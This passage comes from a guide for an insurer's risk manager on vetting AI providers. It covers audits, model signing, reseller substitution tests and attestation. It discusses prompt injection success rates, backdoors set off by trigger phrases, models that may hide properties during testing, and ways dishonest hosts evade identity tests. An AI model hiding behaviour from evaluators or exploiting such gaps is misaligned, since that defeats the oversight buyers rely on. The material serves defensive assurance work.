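Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. Several fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 bills, and it is hard to believe that no publisher had written about either. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. Low scores therefore don't prove that publishers documented nothing. However, earlier work by Pepe and colleagues, which Erfan and colleagues summarise, also found that Hugging Face models come with little information about training datasets,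 bias and licences.

Models that have one kind of documentation tend to have others. Among models that linked to a research paper and named a dataset, 49% of the bills included technical limitations, compared with 7% among models that did neither. An insurer choosing an open-weight embedding model can quickly filter for models that do both, then read their documentation.

### Security test findings

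A summary of security tests is the most useful document in the folder if it is detailed enough. It can show that the provider assessed the model before release (5.2.5-1) and help the insurer decide which tests to run itself (5.2.5-3).

The manager should ask for results per attack as well as the overall rate, because the same rate can describe different risks. In the earlier example, the provider tried 400 hostile documents ten times each, and 2% of the 4,000 attempts succeeded, which makes 80 successes. Perhaps eight documents worked every time and the rest never did, in which case an attacker who found one of the eight would have a dependable attack. Or perhaps any document had a 2% chance on each attempt. An attacker who could try 50 times would then have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming that the attempts were independent. The insurer could block the technique used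 in the eight documents in the first case, but limiting repeated attempts would help more in the second.

The manager also needs to know which safeguards were on during the tests. If the provider tested the model with its own input filter on and the reseller's service doesn't include that filter, the 2% doesn't apply to the insurer. The summary can't cover techniques that attackers invented after the tests.

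Public documents rarely contain results of this quality. In the transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that four of the 13 companies had evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. Only IBM published a risk evaluation with the code and prompts needed to repeat it, and no company published that material for tests of its safeguards. For most providers, the insurer can't reach the top grade on security claims from public material alone. It has to run its own tests or get the provider's test material under the contract.

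### Vulnerability disclosure policies

A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out how outsiders can report a weakness, which systems are in scope and what response to expect. Provision 5.2.2-4 requires providers to publish one. The claim that a provider has done so gets the top grade once the manager has found the published policy.

A policy for reporting flaws doesn't prove that the provider fixes them. The manager can ask how many reports about the model arrived in the past year, how long the provider took to respond, and how many serious ones are still open. The manager should also check the policy's scope carefully. It might cover flaws in the provider's website but exclude prompt injection, which would leave the insurer's testers with nowhere to report their most likely finding.

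Some policies also promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Wan and colleagues included this promise in a group of seven indicators on monitoring after release, along with reporting processes and payments for reported flaws. Companies scored 43% on average across the group, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework sets out how a company will identify and manage catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, from its most capable models. The insurer can use it in due diligence (5.1.2-7) as evidence of how the company makes decisions. Its commitments to prevent model theft are also relevant to provision 5.2.1-4.2, which requires developers to protect confidential weights. But the framework is unlikely to help much with leaks of customers' policies,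 because it addresses far larger harms.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall comes from leaving out commitments that at least one competitor has already made.

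The scores show only whether a written commitment exists, so a company that doesn't keep its commitments could score well, and a careful company with a thin document would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria come from industries with decades more practice. The more useful finding for the manager is that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and an auditor can't test commitments worded like that.

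Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without clear justification. The manager should compare each new version of the framework with the saved copy. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, so the manager should ask who, if anyone, checks that the company follows its own rules.

### Why providers withhold details, and what to ask for instead

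Providers have commercial reasons to leave detail out of these documents. Their training methods and mix of training data are trade secrets that a competitor could copy. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage providers from being open about their data, and that publishing risk results could expose a company to claims from people its model harmed.

Security is the other reason for withholding information. It justifies keeping the text of a working attack out of a public card, but it hardly justifies leaving out the number of attempts, the types of attack or the date of the tests. Companies can also disclose more about security than they sometimes suggest. In the index, eight of the 13 companies described their measures against theft of model weights in enough detail to earn the point. They included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding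 other information.

Confidential disclosure deals with much of this. The provider can let named people read the full test report in a secure online room but not copy it. The insurer's auditor has to be one of them, because otherwise the manager would be asking the auditor to rely on someone's memory of the report. Confidentiality does less to ease a provider's fear of copyright claims, since a court could order the insurer to hand over what it holds. A provider might therefore reasonably refuse to share a list of data sources, even with a customer it trusts.

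A summary checked by a third party avoids that problem, because the insurer never receives the underlying records. The provider writes two pages on its tests or data. An outside security firm reads the full records, compares them with the summary and signs a letter to the provider's customers. The letter should name the model version and list the records the firm read. It should also confirm that the summary's numbers match the records and that it leaves out no serious unresolved weakness. One letter can serve hundreds of customers, so even a small insurer can realistically ask for it.

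The provider will probably choose and pay the firm, so the manager should ask who set the scope and whether the firm could see everything it requested. If the firm only compared documents, a third party has checked that the summary is faithful, but the tests themselves should still be graded only "documented in detail". The firm would have to repeat some of the attacks to raise that grade.

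## Reading a provider's audit reports and certificates

When the supplier risk manager asks how the provider tested its model against prompt injection, the provider may reply only that it is "SOC 2 certified" and holds two ISO certificates. These documents belong in the folder, and unlike a system card they come from a third party. But the grade "checked by a third party" applies only to what that party checked, which probably didn't include prompt injection.

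### What the common reports cover

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. The American accountants' institute AICPA, which created SOC 2, says the report covers controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to the trade publication TechInformed. Security is compulsory, and the company chooses which of the others to include. The company also writes its own controls, and the auditor judges whether they meet SOC 2's criteria. Because the auditor issues an opinion rather than a certificate, the term "SOC 2 certified" is, strictly speaking, incorrect.

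A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months. If the assistant supported a critical function, a Type I report wouldn't satisfy the DORA rules.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. A certificate means that an outside body found that the company has a working system for assessing its risks, choosing controls, auditing itself and correcting problems. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. It is often a single page and doesn't list tests or exceptions, so the manager should also ask for the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company chose and justifies those it left out.

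ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same approach to AI. A certified provider could document that its model is easy to manipulate, have an executive accept the risk, and still release it.

STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's public register of companies assessed against its AI Controls Matrix. A Level 1 entry is based only on a questionnaire that the provider fills in about itself. Level 2 adds ISO/IEC 42001 certification by an outside body.

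The insurer wants to know whether the company is secure, whether it manages its risks well, and whether the model behaves securely under attack. Each report covers some of these questions.

| Report | Security of the company | Quality of its management process | Security of the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of controls on one date | In part | No |
| SOC 2 Type II | Design and operation over months | In part | At most, whether the provider carried out its own tests |
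| ISO/IEC 27001 | In part, from a sample of controls | Yes, for information security | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Very little | Yes, for AI | At most, whether the provider has a process for testing |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | Provider's own answers | Provider's own answers | Provider's own answers about its tests |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Mostly the provider's own answers | Yes, through ISO/IEC 42001 | Mostly the provider's own answers about its tests |

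The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix comes closest to the last column. Under its guidelines for auditing model providers, the auditor confirms that the provider tests its models against evasion, extraction, poisoning and misuse, and that it deals with the findings. The auditor also checks for regular red teaming of both inputs and outputs, in which testers act as attackers. However, as elsewhere in the matrix, the guidelines set no threshold for passing.

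### An invented SOC 2 report

Suppose the provider, Example Model Company, sends a 90-page SOC 2 Type II report. The manager should read these parts first.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Service | The Example API, and the systems on which the company develops, stores and releases its models. Copies of the models that cloud companies run are out of scope. |
| Period | 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 |
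| Criteria | Security and confidentiality |
| Opinion | In all material respects, the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively throughout the period. |
| Control 14 | The company removes leavers' access within 24 hours. The auditor examined 25 of 212 leavers. Three kept their access for between 9 and 31 days, one of them to the store of model weights. None of the three logged in after leaving. |
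| Control 22 | The head of security signs a security assessment before each model release. The auditor examined the records for all six releases and found no exceptions. |
| Carved-out suppliers | Example Hosting (data centres), Example Ratings (people who rate model outputs) |
| Assumed customer controls | Customers protect and replace their access keys, set how long the service keeps conversations, and check outputs before acting on them. |

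The manager first checks which service the report covers. The insurer's reseller runs its own copy of the model, so this report covers the company that built the model but not the machines that answer the insurer's customers. The manager needs the reseller's own SOC 2 report for those machines, and should check that it names the AI service, because a large cloud company may sell hundreds of services and include only some in its report. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly tells auditors to confirm that a provider's outside audits cover its training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure.

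The insurer's model snapshot is dated 15 September 2026, eleven weeks after the audit period ended. The provider may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since June. The provider writes this letter and the auditor doesn't check it, so the manager should grade it "asserted".

The provider left availability, processing integrity and privacy out of the criteria. Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and on time, judged against what the company promised. A provider that promises very little about its model's answers could meet it easily, even if those answers were poor.

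The opinion here is unqualified, which is the best of four kinds. A qualified opinion is favorable except for a particular problem. An adverse opinion means the problems are too widespread for such an exception, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to reach an opinion.

A manager who read only the auditor's opinion would miss the three leavers. If the sample was typical, about 25 of the 212 leavers kept their access too long. The auditor evidently didn't think this serious enough to qualify the opinion, perhaps because none of the three logged in after leaving. An insurer worried about model tampering may reasonably take it more seriously, and should ask what the provider changed and whether anyone has tested the change. A clean sample would not have ruled out the problem. If 11 of the 212 leavers had kept their access too long, a random sample of 25 would have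 missed all of them about a quarter of the time.

Control 22 provides less of the evidence the insurer has been seeking than it appears to, because the auditor checked only that a signed assessment existed for each release. The auditor would report no exception for a model that failed half of its security tests, as long as the head of security signed the assessment.

A carve-out leaves a supplier's own controls outside the auditor's work. Under the less common inclusive method, the auditor tests those controls too, but the supplier has to agree. The manager should ask what data each carved-out supplier holds and whether it has its own report. Example Ratings matters despite its small role, because the outputs it rates might include customers' conversations.

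The last row lists controls the auditor assumed the provider's customers run. The reseller's report will probably contain a similar list, and the manager should write the responsible team and its evidence beside each item. The platform team can show when it last replaced the gateway's access keys. But nobody at the insurer checks the assistant's answers before the insurer's customers read them, so the assumption that someone does is false. The insurer has to rely on other controls, such as the limits on the policy lookup.

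Having read all this, the manager can set the report against the European Standard.

| Requirement | What the report supports | What the insurer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protect confidential weights and data (5.2.1-4.2) | An outsider tested access controls and found three late removals | Proof that the provider fixed the problem |
| Assess models before release (5.2.5-1) | Assessments took place for six earlier releases | The assessment of its own version, with results |
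| Protect customers' conversations (5.2.1-4) | Nothing about the reseller's machines | The reseller's report |
| Withstand attacks (5.1.2-2) | Nothing | Test results |
| Record public training data (5.2.4-2) | Nothing | The provider's records, or an outsider's check of them |
| Share test findings (5.2.5-3) | Nothing | The findings or a summary |
| Give notice of security updates (5.4.1-1) | Nothing | Past notices and a contact |

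The report is useful evidence about how the provider protects its systems, but it does not settle any of the four subjects on which the insurer requires documented answers before signing.

### A breach at a supplier

In November 2025, an attacker stole data about OpenAI's customers by breaking into Mixpanel, not OpenAI itself. Mixpanel is an outside firm that OpenAI used to analyse how people used the website for its programming interface. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), the attacker got in with a phishing text message, and Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 8 November. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), published on 26 November, gives the date of discovery as 9 November and the date OpenAI received the affected dataset as 25 November.

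The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI said that no chats, requests to its models, passwords or access keys were exposed and that the incident "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems." In December it clarified that the incident had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began wider security reviews of its suppliers.

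The case shows why carve-outs matter. Even if an auditor had found every control at OpenAI working, customers' details would still have leaked from a company outside the audit. The leak doesn't show that anything in OpenAI's audit reports was wrong, and the notice doesn't mention SOC 2. An analytics firm might not appear among the carved-out suppliers, because a SOC 2 report has to name only those whose controls the company needs to meet the criteria. For other suppliers, the auditor looks at how the company manages them, under criterion CC 9.2. The manager should therefore ask for the full list of suppliers that receive customers' data, including data about the insurer's own staff.

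The stolen details were also useful to attackers. OpenAI warned customers to expect phishing, and account holders on such a site are often the engineers who manage a company's access keys. If the same thing happened to the insurer's reseller, the 24-hour notice the insurer asked for in its contract wouldn't apply, because that clause covers only conversations and tampering with the model. The insurer should extend the clause to account data held by suppliers.

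### The allegations against Delve

A report is worth reading closely only if the auditor did the work. Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits such as SOC 2. In March 2026, an anonymous accuser alleged in *Delve* that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that "rubber stamp reports", and skipped major requirements (DeepDelver, 2026). Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade site, reported the accuser's claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, and that some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions.

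Delve denies the allegations. According to TechInformed, it said that it doesn't conduct audits or issue fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can bring their own auditor. It also offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. Inc. reported that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, and that several clients, including Lovable and Wispr Flow, had announced they were moving to competitors. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as parting ways.

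Neither TechInformed nor The Tech reported a finding against Delve by a court, a regulator or a professional body, so these remain allegations. The template explanation is plausible for some of them, because companies with similar software have similar controls, and a template's grammatical errors would recur in every report that used it. The allegation that conclusions were written before the auditor had tested anything is more serious, because templates wouldn't explain it.

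*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, warns that companies may be liable for flawed certifications they relied on. To reduce the insurer's risk, the manager should look for details a template can't supply, such as the number of staff who left during the period. A dishonest author could invent those too, so the manager should also find the audit firm in the official register of licensed accountants and use the contact details there to ask whether it issued the report. It is also worth asking who chose the samples and who wrote up the results.

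### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives developers one interface to more than 100 models. The insurer could easily be using it for its assistant. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reported that attackers had published two malicious versions of its package on 24 March 2026. Both versions contained code to steal cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and they were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM believed that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used when preparing releases.

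At the time, LiteLLM described itself on its website as certified under SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, TechInformed noted. TechInformed also cited a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would recertify with Vanta, another compliance company, and look for independent auditors, but didn't mention Delve. There is no evidence linking Delve's work to the attack. Even a sound audit might not have prevented it, because the attackers apparently got in through another company's compromised tool.

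Customers' own controls affected their exposure. LiteLLM said that the attack didn't affect people who ran its official container image, which fixes the exact version of each component. Those who installed whatever version was newest during the attack could have received the malware.

LiteLLM later completed its recertification, and its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says an independent auditor validated the new report. Then, on 21 October 2026, the company's own release pipeline "built, signed and published" another malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) confirmed that this time the malware was in both the official container images and the package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software.

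The attack was possible because in May LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but never revoked the key, and in October an attacker used the key to take control of the company's code (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could reach.

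LiteLLM said that the attacker had to defeat several independent security controls and that its private enterprise release was unaffected. It has since published an account of why the changes it made after March didn't prevent the second attack.

The October attack doesn't show that the new audit was unsound. LiteLLM's announcement doesn't give the audit period, so it isn't clear whether the auditor's tests covered the months after May. An auditor who samples access records could also miss a single forgotten key. The manager can ask a gateway supplier for a list of every key or password it exposed during the past year and the date it revoked each one.

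### Who checks the auditors

SOC 2 auditors are licensed accounting firms, and other accountants periodically review their work. TechInformed reported that the AICPA says auditors should be independent in fact and appearance. The company under audit still chooses and pays the auditor, as it does for its financial accounts. An auditor that signs a false report risks losing its licence, but only if somebody notices, which is less likely when customers file reports without reading them.

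A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses whether the certifiers that issue ISO certificates are competent and impartial. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for certifiers that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI. Certifiers can sell certificates without accreditation, so the manager should look for the accreditation body's mark and confirm the accreditation on that body's website. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't extend to ISO/IEC 42001. An accredited certifier has shown only that it can judge a management system, which takes different skills from testing a model by attacking it.

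The market for such skills is still young. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies offering AI assurance in the UK, which together added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms were a relatively small part of that market and faced many barriers. The number of companies does not show how good they are, and because the market is young, buyers have few past results by which to judge an assessor.

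Some newer schemes assess AI products as well as the companies behind them. The British standards body BSI, which also sells certification, launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The language model scheme is the most relevant to the insurer, but good performance isn't evidence of security. A provider that presents a certificate from this scheme should be able to say whether the assessors attacked the model, and which version they tested.

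Even competent, independent auditors can answer the wrong question. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the American civil liberties group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of assessment could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. SOC 2 audits can have the same problem, because the provider chooses the service to be audited, most of the criteria and the controls.

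Customers can use that flexibility too. The insurer, ideally with other customers, could ask the provider to add a control to its next SOC 2 report that blocks a model's release if more than 1% of the attempts in the provider's prompt injection tests succeed. The auditor would then have to examine the results as well as the signature. The provider would still choose the attacks, so the customers should also ask for a description of them and when it last added new ones.

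## Checking which model is being served

The system card, test summary and audit reports in the supplier risk manager's folder all describe a model with a particular name and date, but the assistant's answers come from whatever the reseller runs behind its interface. If that is a different model, the documents describe one the insurer doesn't use. The insurer can check this quite well for a model it downloads, but for a hosted model it can mostly gather only indirect evidence, unless the host runs the model on special hardware.

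### Verifying a downloaded model

The insurer runs the embedding model for document search on its own machines, so it can compare the files' hashes with the published ones. But an attacker who has taken over the download page can replace both the model and the hashes. A digital signature is harder to fake, because only the holder of the private key can produce it.

The Open Source Security Foundation, OpenSSF, publishes a signature format for models and a free tool that uses it. Signing and verifying take five steps:

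1. The developer's tool computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and settings. It writes each file's path and hash into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.
2. The developer signs the whole manifest once. It can use its own key or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an account the developer logs in to, so that nobody has to guard a long-lived key.
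3. The developer publishes the signature as a separate file beside the model.
4. The insurer downloads both and runs the tool's `verify` command. With a Sigstore signature, it has to state whose signature it expects and which company vouches for that login, as the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.
5. The tool hashes the downloaded files again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. A single changed byte makes the check fail.

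One signature over the whole list also stops an attacker from mixing genuine files from different releases, such as the current weights with an old settings file that has a known flaw.

The insurer should take the signer's expected identity from the contract or from an earlier release it trusts, not from the download page. An attacker who controls that page can put a different email address there and sign the altered model with a valid signature. The insurer should also verify the files each time the model loads, because someone could alter them on the insurer's own servers. An auditor can test this control by changing one byte in a copy of the model and trying to deploy it.

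A valid signature shows that someone with control of the developer's signing identity signed exactly these files, but not that the files are safe. A backdoor is hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would sign the backdoored model as usual. An attacker inside the release process can also obtain a genuine signature, as happened at LiteLLM in October. Testing can't rule out a backdoor either. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during tests leaves the same record as a model without it.

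Not every developer signs its models. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped build the signing tool, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the format. When two embedding models perform about equally well, a signature on one is a good reason to choose it.

### Why published hashes don't help with a hosted model

ETSI's duty to release hashes (5.2.4-1.2) covers only components that a Developer hands over, and the insurer receives only text.

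The reseller could verify its own copy of the model and send the insurer the record. That record is worth asking for, but it shows only which file was on a disk, not which model answered a particular customer. The reseller may also have quantised the model, storing each weight with less precision so that the model costs less to run. The files would then no longer match the published hashes, although the reseller might honestly consider it the same model.

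A model's answers about its own identity are even weaker evidence of which model is being served. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several open-weight models and found that their answers usually named a model family and a developer. Direct questions about size or quantisation succeeded less than 5% of the time, and one line in the system prompt could often make the answer name a competitor's model.

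### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model generates text partly at random, so its answers to the same question can vary, but the mix of answers is characteristic of the model. Asked to continue a sentence about a bank, one model might mention London in seven replies out of ten and another in two. A statistical identity test compares the mix of answers from the interface with the mix from a reference, a copy of the model that the tester trusts.

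The tester sends the same prompts to both, with the same settings, and collects several answers to each. A common way to compare them is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two reference answers to the same prompt, and $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the interface. The function $k$ measures how similar two answers are, for example by counting the positions at which both have the same character. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many pairs. The tester adds the average similarities within the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets.

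Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the interface. If a reference answer and an interface answer also match at 12 positions on average, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0, and the sets look alike. If they match at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

Chance alone can produce a gap, so the tester shuffles all the answers into two random sets, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a gap at least as large as the real one, the test flags the interface.

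Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this method to companies that sell access to Meta's open-weight Llama models. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions. They also tested 31 interfaces at nine companies in summer 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose interfaces all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no company saw the results before publication.

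A flag in that study meant only that the answers differed from those produced by Meta's weights. The cause could have been a different model, quantisation or a badly implemented setting.

The method works much less well against a host that tries to hide a substitution. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a quantised version of the same model. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised version, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would by chance. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

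Honest hosts cause the opposite problem, because their different default settings and added instructions also change the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that adjusts for shifts affecting all the answers and then counts the individual answers that still look odd. When a simulated host replaced 10% of answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests. An MMD test calibrated to tolerate the same honest differences detected no replacements in the two settings where the company compared the two tests. The new test also detected nothing in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

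That test needs the claimed model's weights, because it calculates how unlikely each answer would be under that model. The insurer doesn't have the weights, so its best available reference is the provider's own interface. A match would show that the reseller's service behaves like the provider's, but not that either of them runs the model described in the system card.

### What researchers found at resellers

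In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers and tested 24 interfaces at three of them. They sent each interface a set of questions and used a fingerprinting tool to match the replies to a library of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In tests on interfaces the researchers had built themselves, the tool wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions.

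A model could pass the fingerprint test and still perform worse than normal. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three services but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own interface. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut the model's reasoning budget to save money. The provider's published results might therefore not apply even when an insurer is getting the right model.

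The share of failures doesn't apply to the insurer's reseller, because Zhang and colleagues left out documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure. The insurer buys under contract from a cloud company with a known address.

*KBF* (2026) tested models at the edge of their knowledge and found 7 of 28 unofficial interfaces inconsistent with the advertised model. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) adapted this method to test 20 independent resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, Wu and colleagues chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models tended to miss. They asked each question five times and compared the scores with those from the provider's own interface.

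Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price had at least one model flagged, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. Wu and colleagues retested 35 pairs of reseller and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven gained or lost a flag, so a single test is weak evidence whether or not it flags a model.

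They also simulated resellers that secretly replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of a cheaper model. The table shows how often the test flagged them.

| Share of answers replaced | Replaced by GPT-6 Luna | Replaced by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 47% |
| 25% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 78% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A reseller that sent a quarter of its requests to Luna, a model from the same family, would almost always have passed the check. The real detection rates are probably even lower, because the researchers had chosen the questions using answers from the same substitute models.

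Two simpler checks in the study would also suit the insurer. Wu and colleagues compared the number of input tokens (the pieces of text resellers charge for) that each reseller reported with the number the official interface reported for an identical request. Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more. The extra tokens might be hidden instructions or odd accounting, and the insurer would want to know which. Four resellers also returned requests to use a tool when the researchers had explicitly forbidden it. The insurer's orchestration software must therefore control whether a policy lookup runs, whatever the reseller returns.

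### A test the insurer can afford

The platform team could write 30 questions about invented policies and keep them private so that the reseller can't recognise them. It would ask each question ten times through the live gateway and ten times through a small account with the provider, on the same day and with the same settings. That makes 600 short answers and should cost a few euros. The team would then run the MMD test on the two sets of answers, score both sets against a key it wrote beforehand, and compare the scores and token counts.

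At a 5% threshold, the MMD test would wrongly flag about one honest reseller in twenty. Different defaults on the two services could also cause an honest reseller to fail. The team should therefore repeat a failed test before the manager contacts the reseller, and ask for an explanation before alleging anything.

A pass makes it unlikely that the reseller has entirely replaced the model with a much weaker one, but a closely related model could still be answering some of the requests. On the insurer's scale of evidence, the claim that the two services behave alike gets the top grade, "reproducible by the deployer", while the claim that the named model produced the answers is still only "asserted".

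### When the provider says that another model may answer

A provider may also replace the model openly. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card that safeguards limited the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, drew attention to the passage because users would get no notice when this happened. Within days, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", an older model, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did (WinBuzzer, 2026).

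The arrangement continued with Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's help page, most queries that its safeguards block may instead get a response from its "next-most-capable model".

Few of an insurer's customers ask anything that such safeguards would catch, but its security testers write prompts that look like attacks. Suppose they send 500. Fable answers 440, of which 4 succeed as attacks, and the fallback model answers the other 60, of which 6 succeed. The testers report that 2% of attacks succeeded, but the rate was 0.9% for Fable and 10% for the fallback.

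Averaging the two hides a weakness, because an attacker who works out which wording triggers the fallback can choose to attack the weaker model. The insurer should therefore test the fallback as a separate component, list it in the bill of materials, and log which model answered each request. The log will be accurate only if the reseller passes on the notice that a fallback took place. Otherwise, all 500 requests will be logged as "Fable", including those the fallback answered. The manager should ask where the notice appears in the reseller's responses, and the platform team should check that the gateway records it.

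Fallbacks also complicate identity tests, since a prompt that triggers one will make an honest provider look dishonest. Bland questions about burst pipes avoid this, but they reveal nothing about the requests that are sent to the fallback model. A model's name can also mislead when there is no fallback. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) argues that a provider's ordinary operations can break the link between a model's name and what customers receive, even when the provider considers it the same model throughout.

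### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation replaces guesswork about the answers with a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. For a hosted model, it could work like this:

1. The host starts the enclave, and the chip computes hashes of the software that loads.
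2. That software hashes the model's weights as it loads them and creates an encryption key that never leaves the enclave.
3. The chip signs a statement containing these hashes and the public half of the new key. It uses a secret key that nobody can extract from the hardware.
4. The insurer's gateway checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key. It then compares the hashes with values that the insurer already trusts.
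5. If everything matches, the gateway encrypts the customer's question so that only this enclave can read it.

The model provider can publish a hash of its weights without revealing the weights, and an outside tester can include the same hash in its report. The insurer could then use the hash to confirm that the model answering its customers is the one the tester examined.

An attestation covers only what the software measures. A host can run a model in an enclave and truthfully advertise "confidential computing" without including the weights in the attestation. Customers' data would be better protected, but the insurer would know no more about which model was being served.

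### The Attestable Audits prototype

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to the evaluation itself. The provider sends its encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends its encrypted tests to the same enclave. This hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the provider, so the provider can't train the model to pass them. The enclave runs the tests and publishes the result in a public log, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the tests.

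When a customer later uses the service, another enclave loads a model only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with a statement linking it to the customer's question, the model and the audit result. For the insurer, this would almost completely answer the question at the start of this section.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with a small Llama model, quantised to save memory, and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks.

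| | In an enclave | Same processor type, no enclave | Ordinary graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

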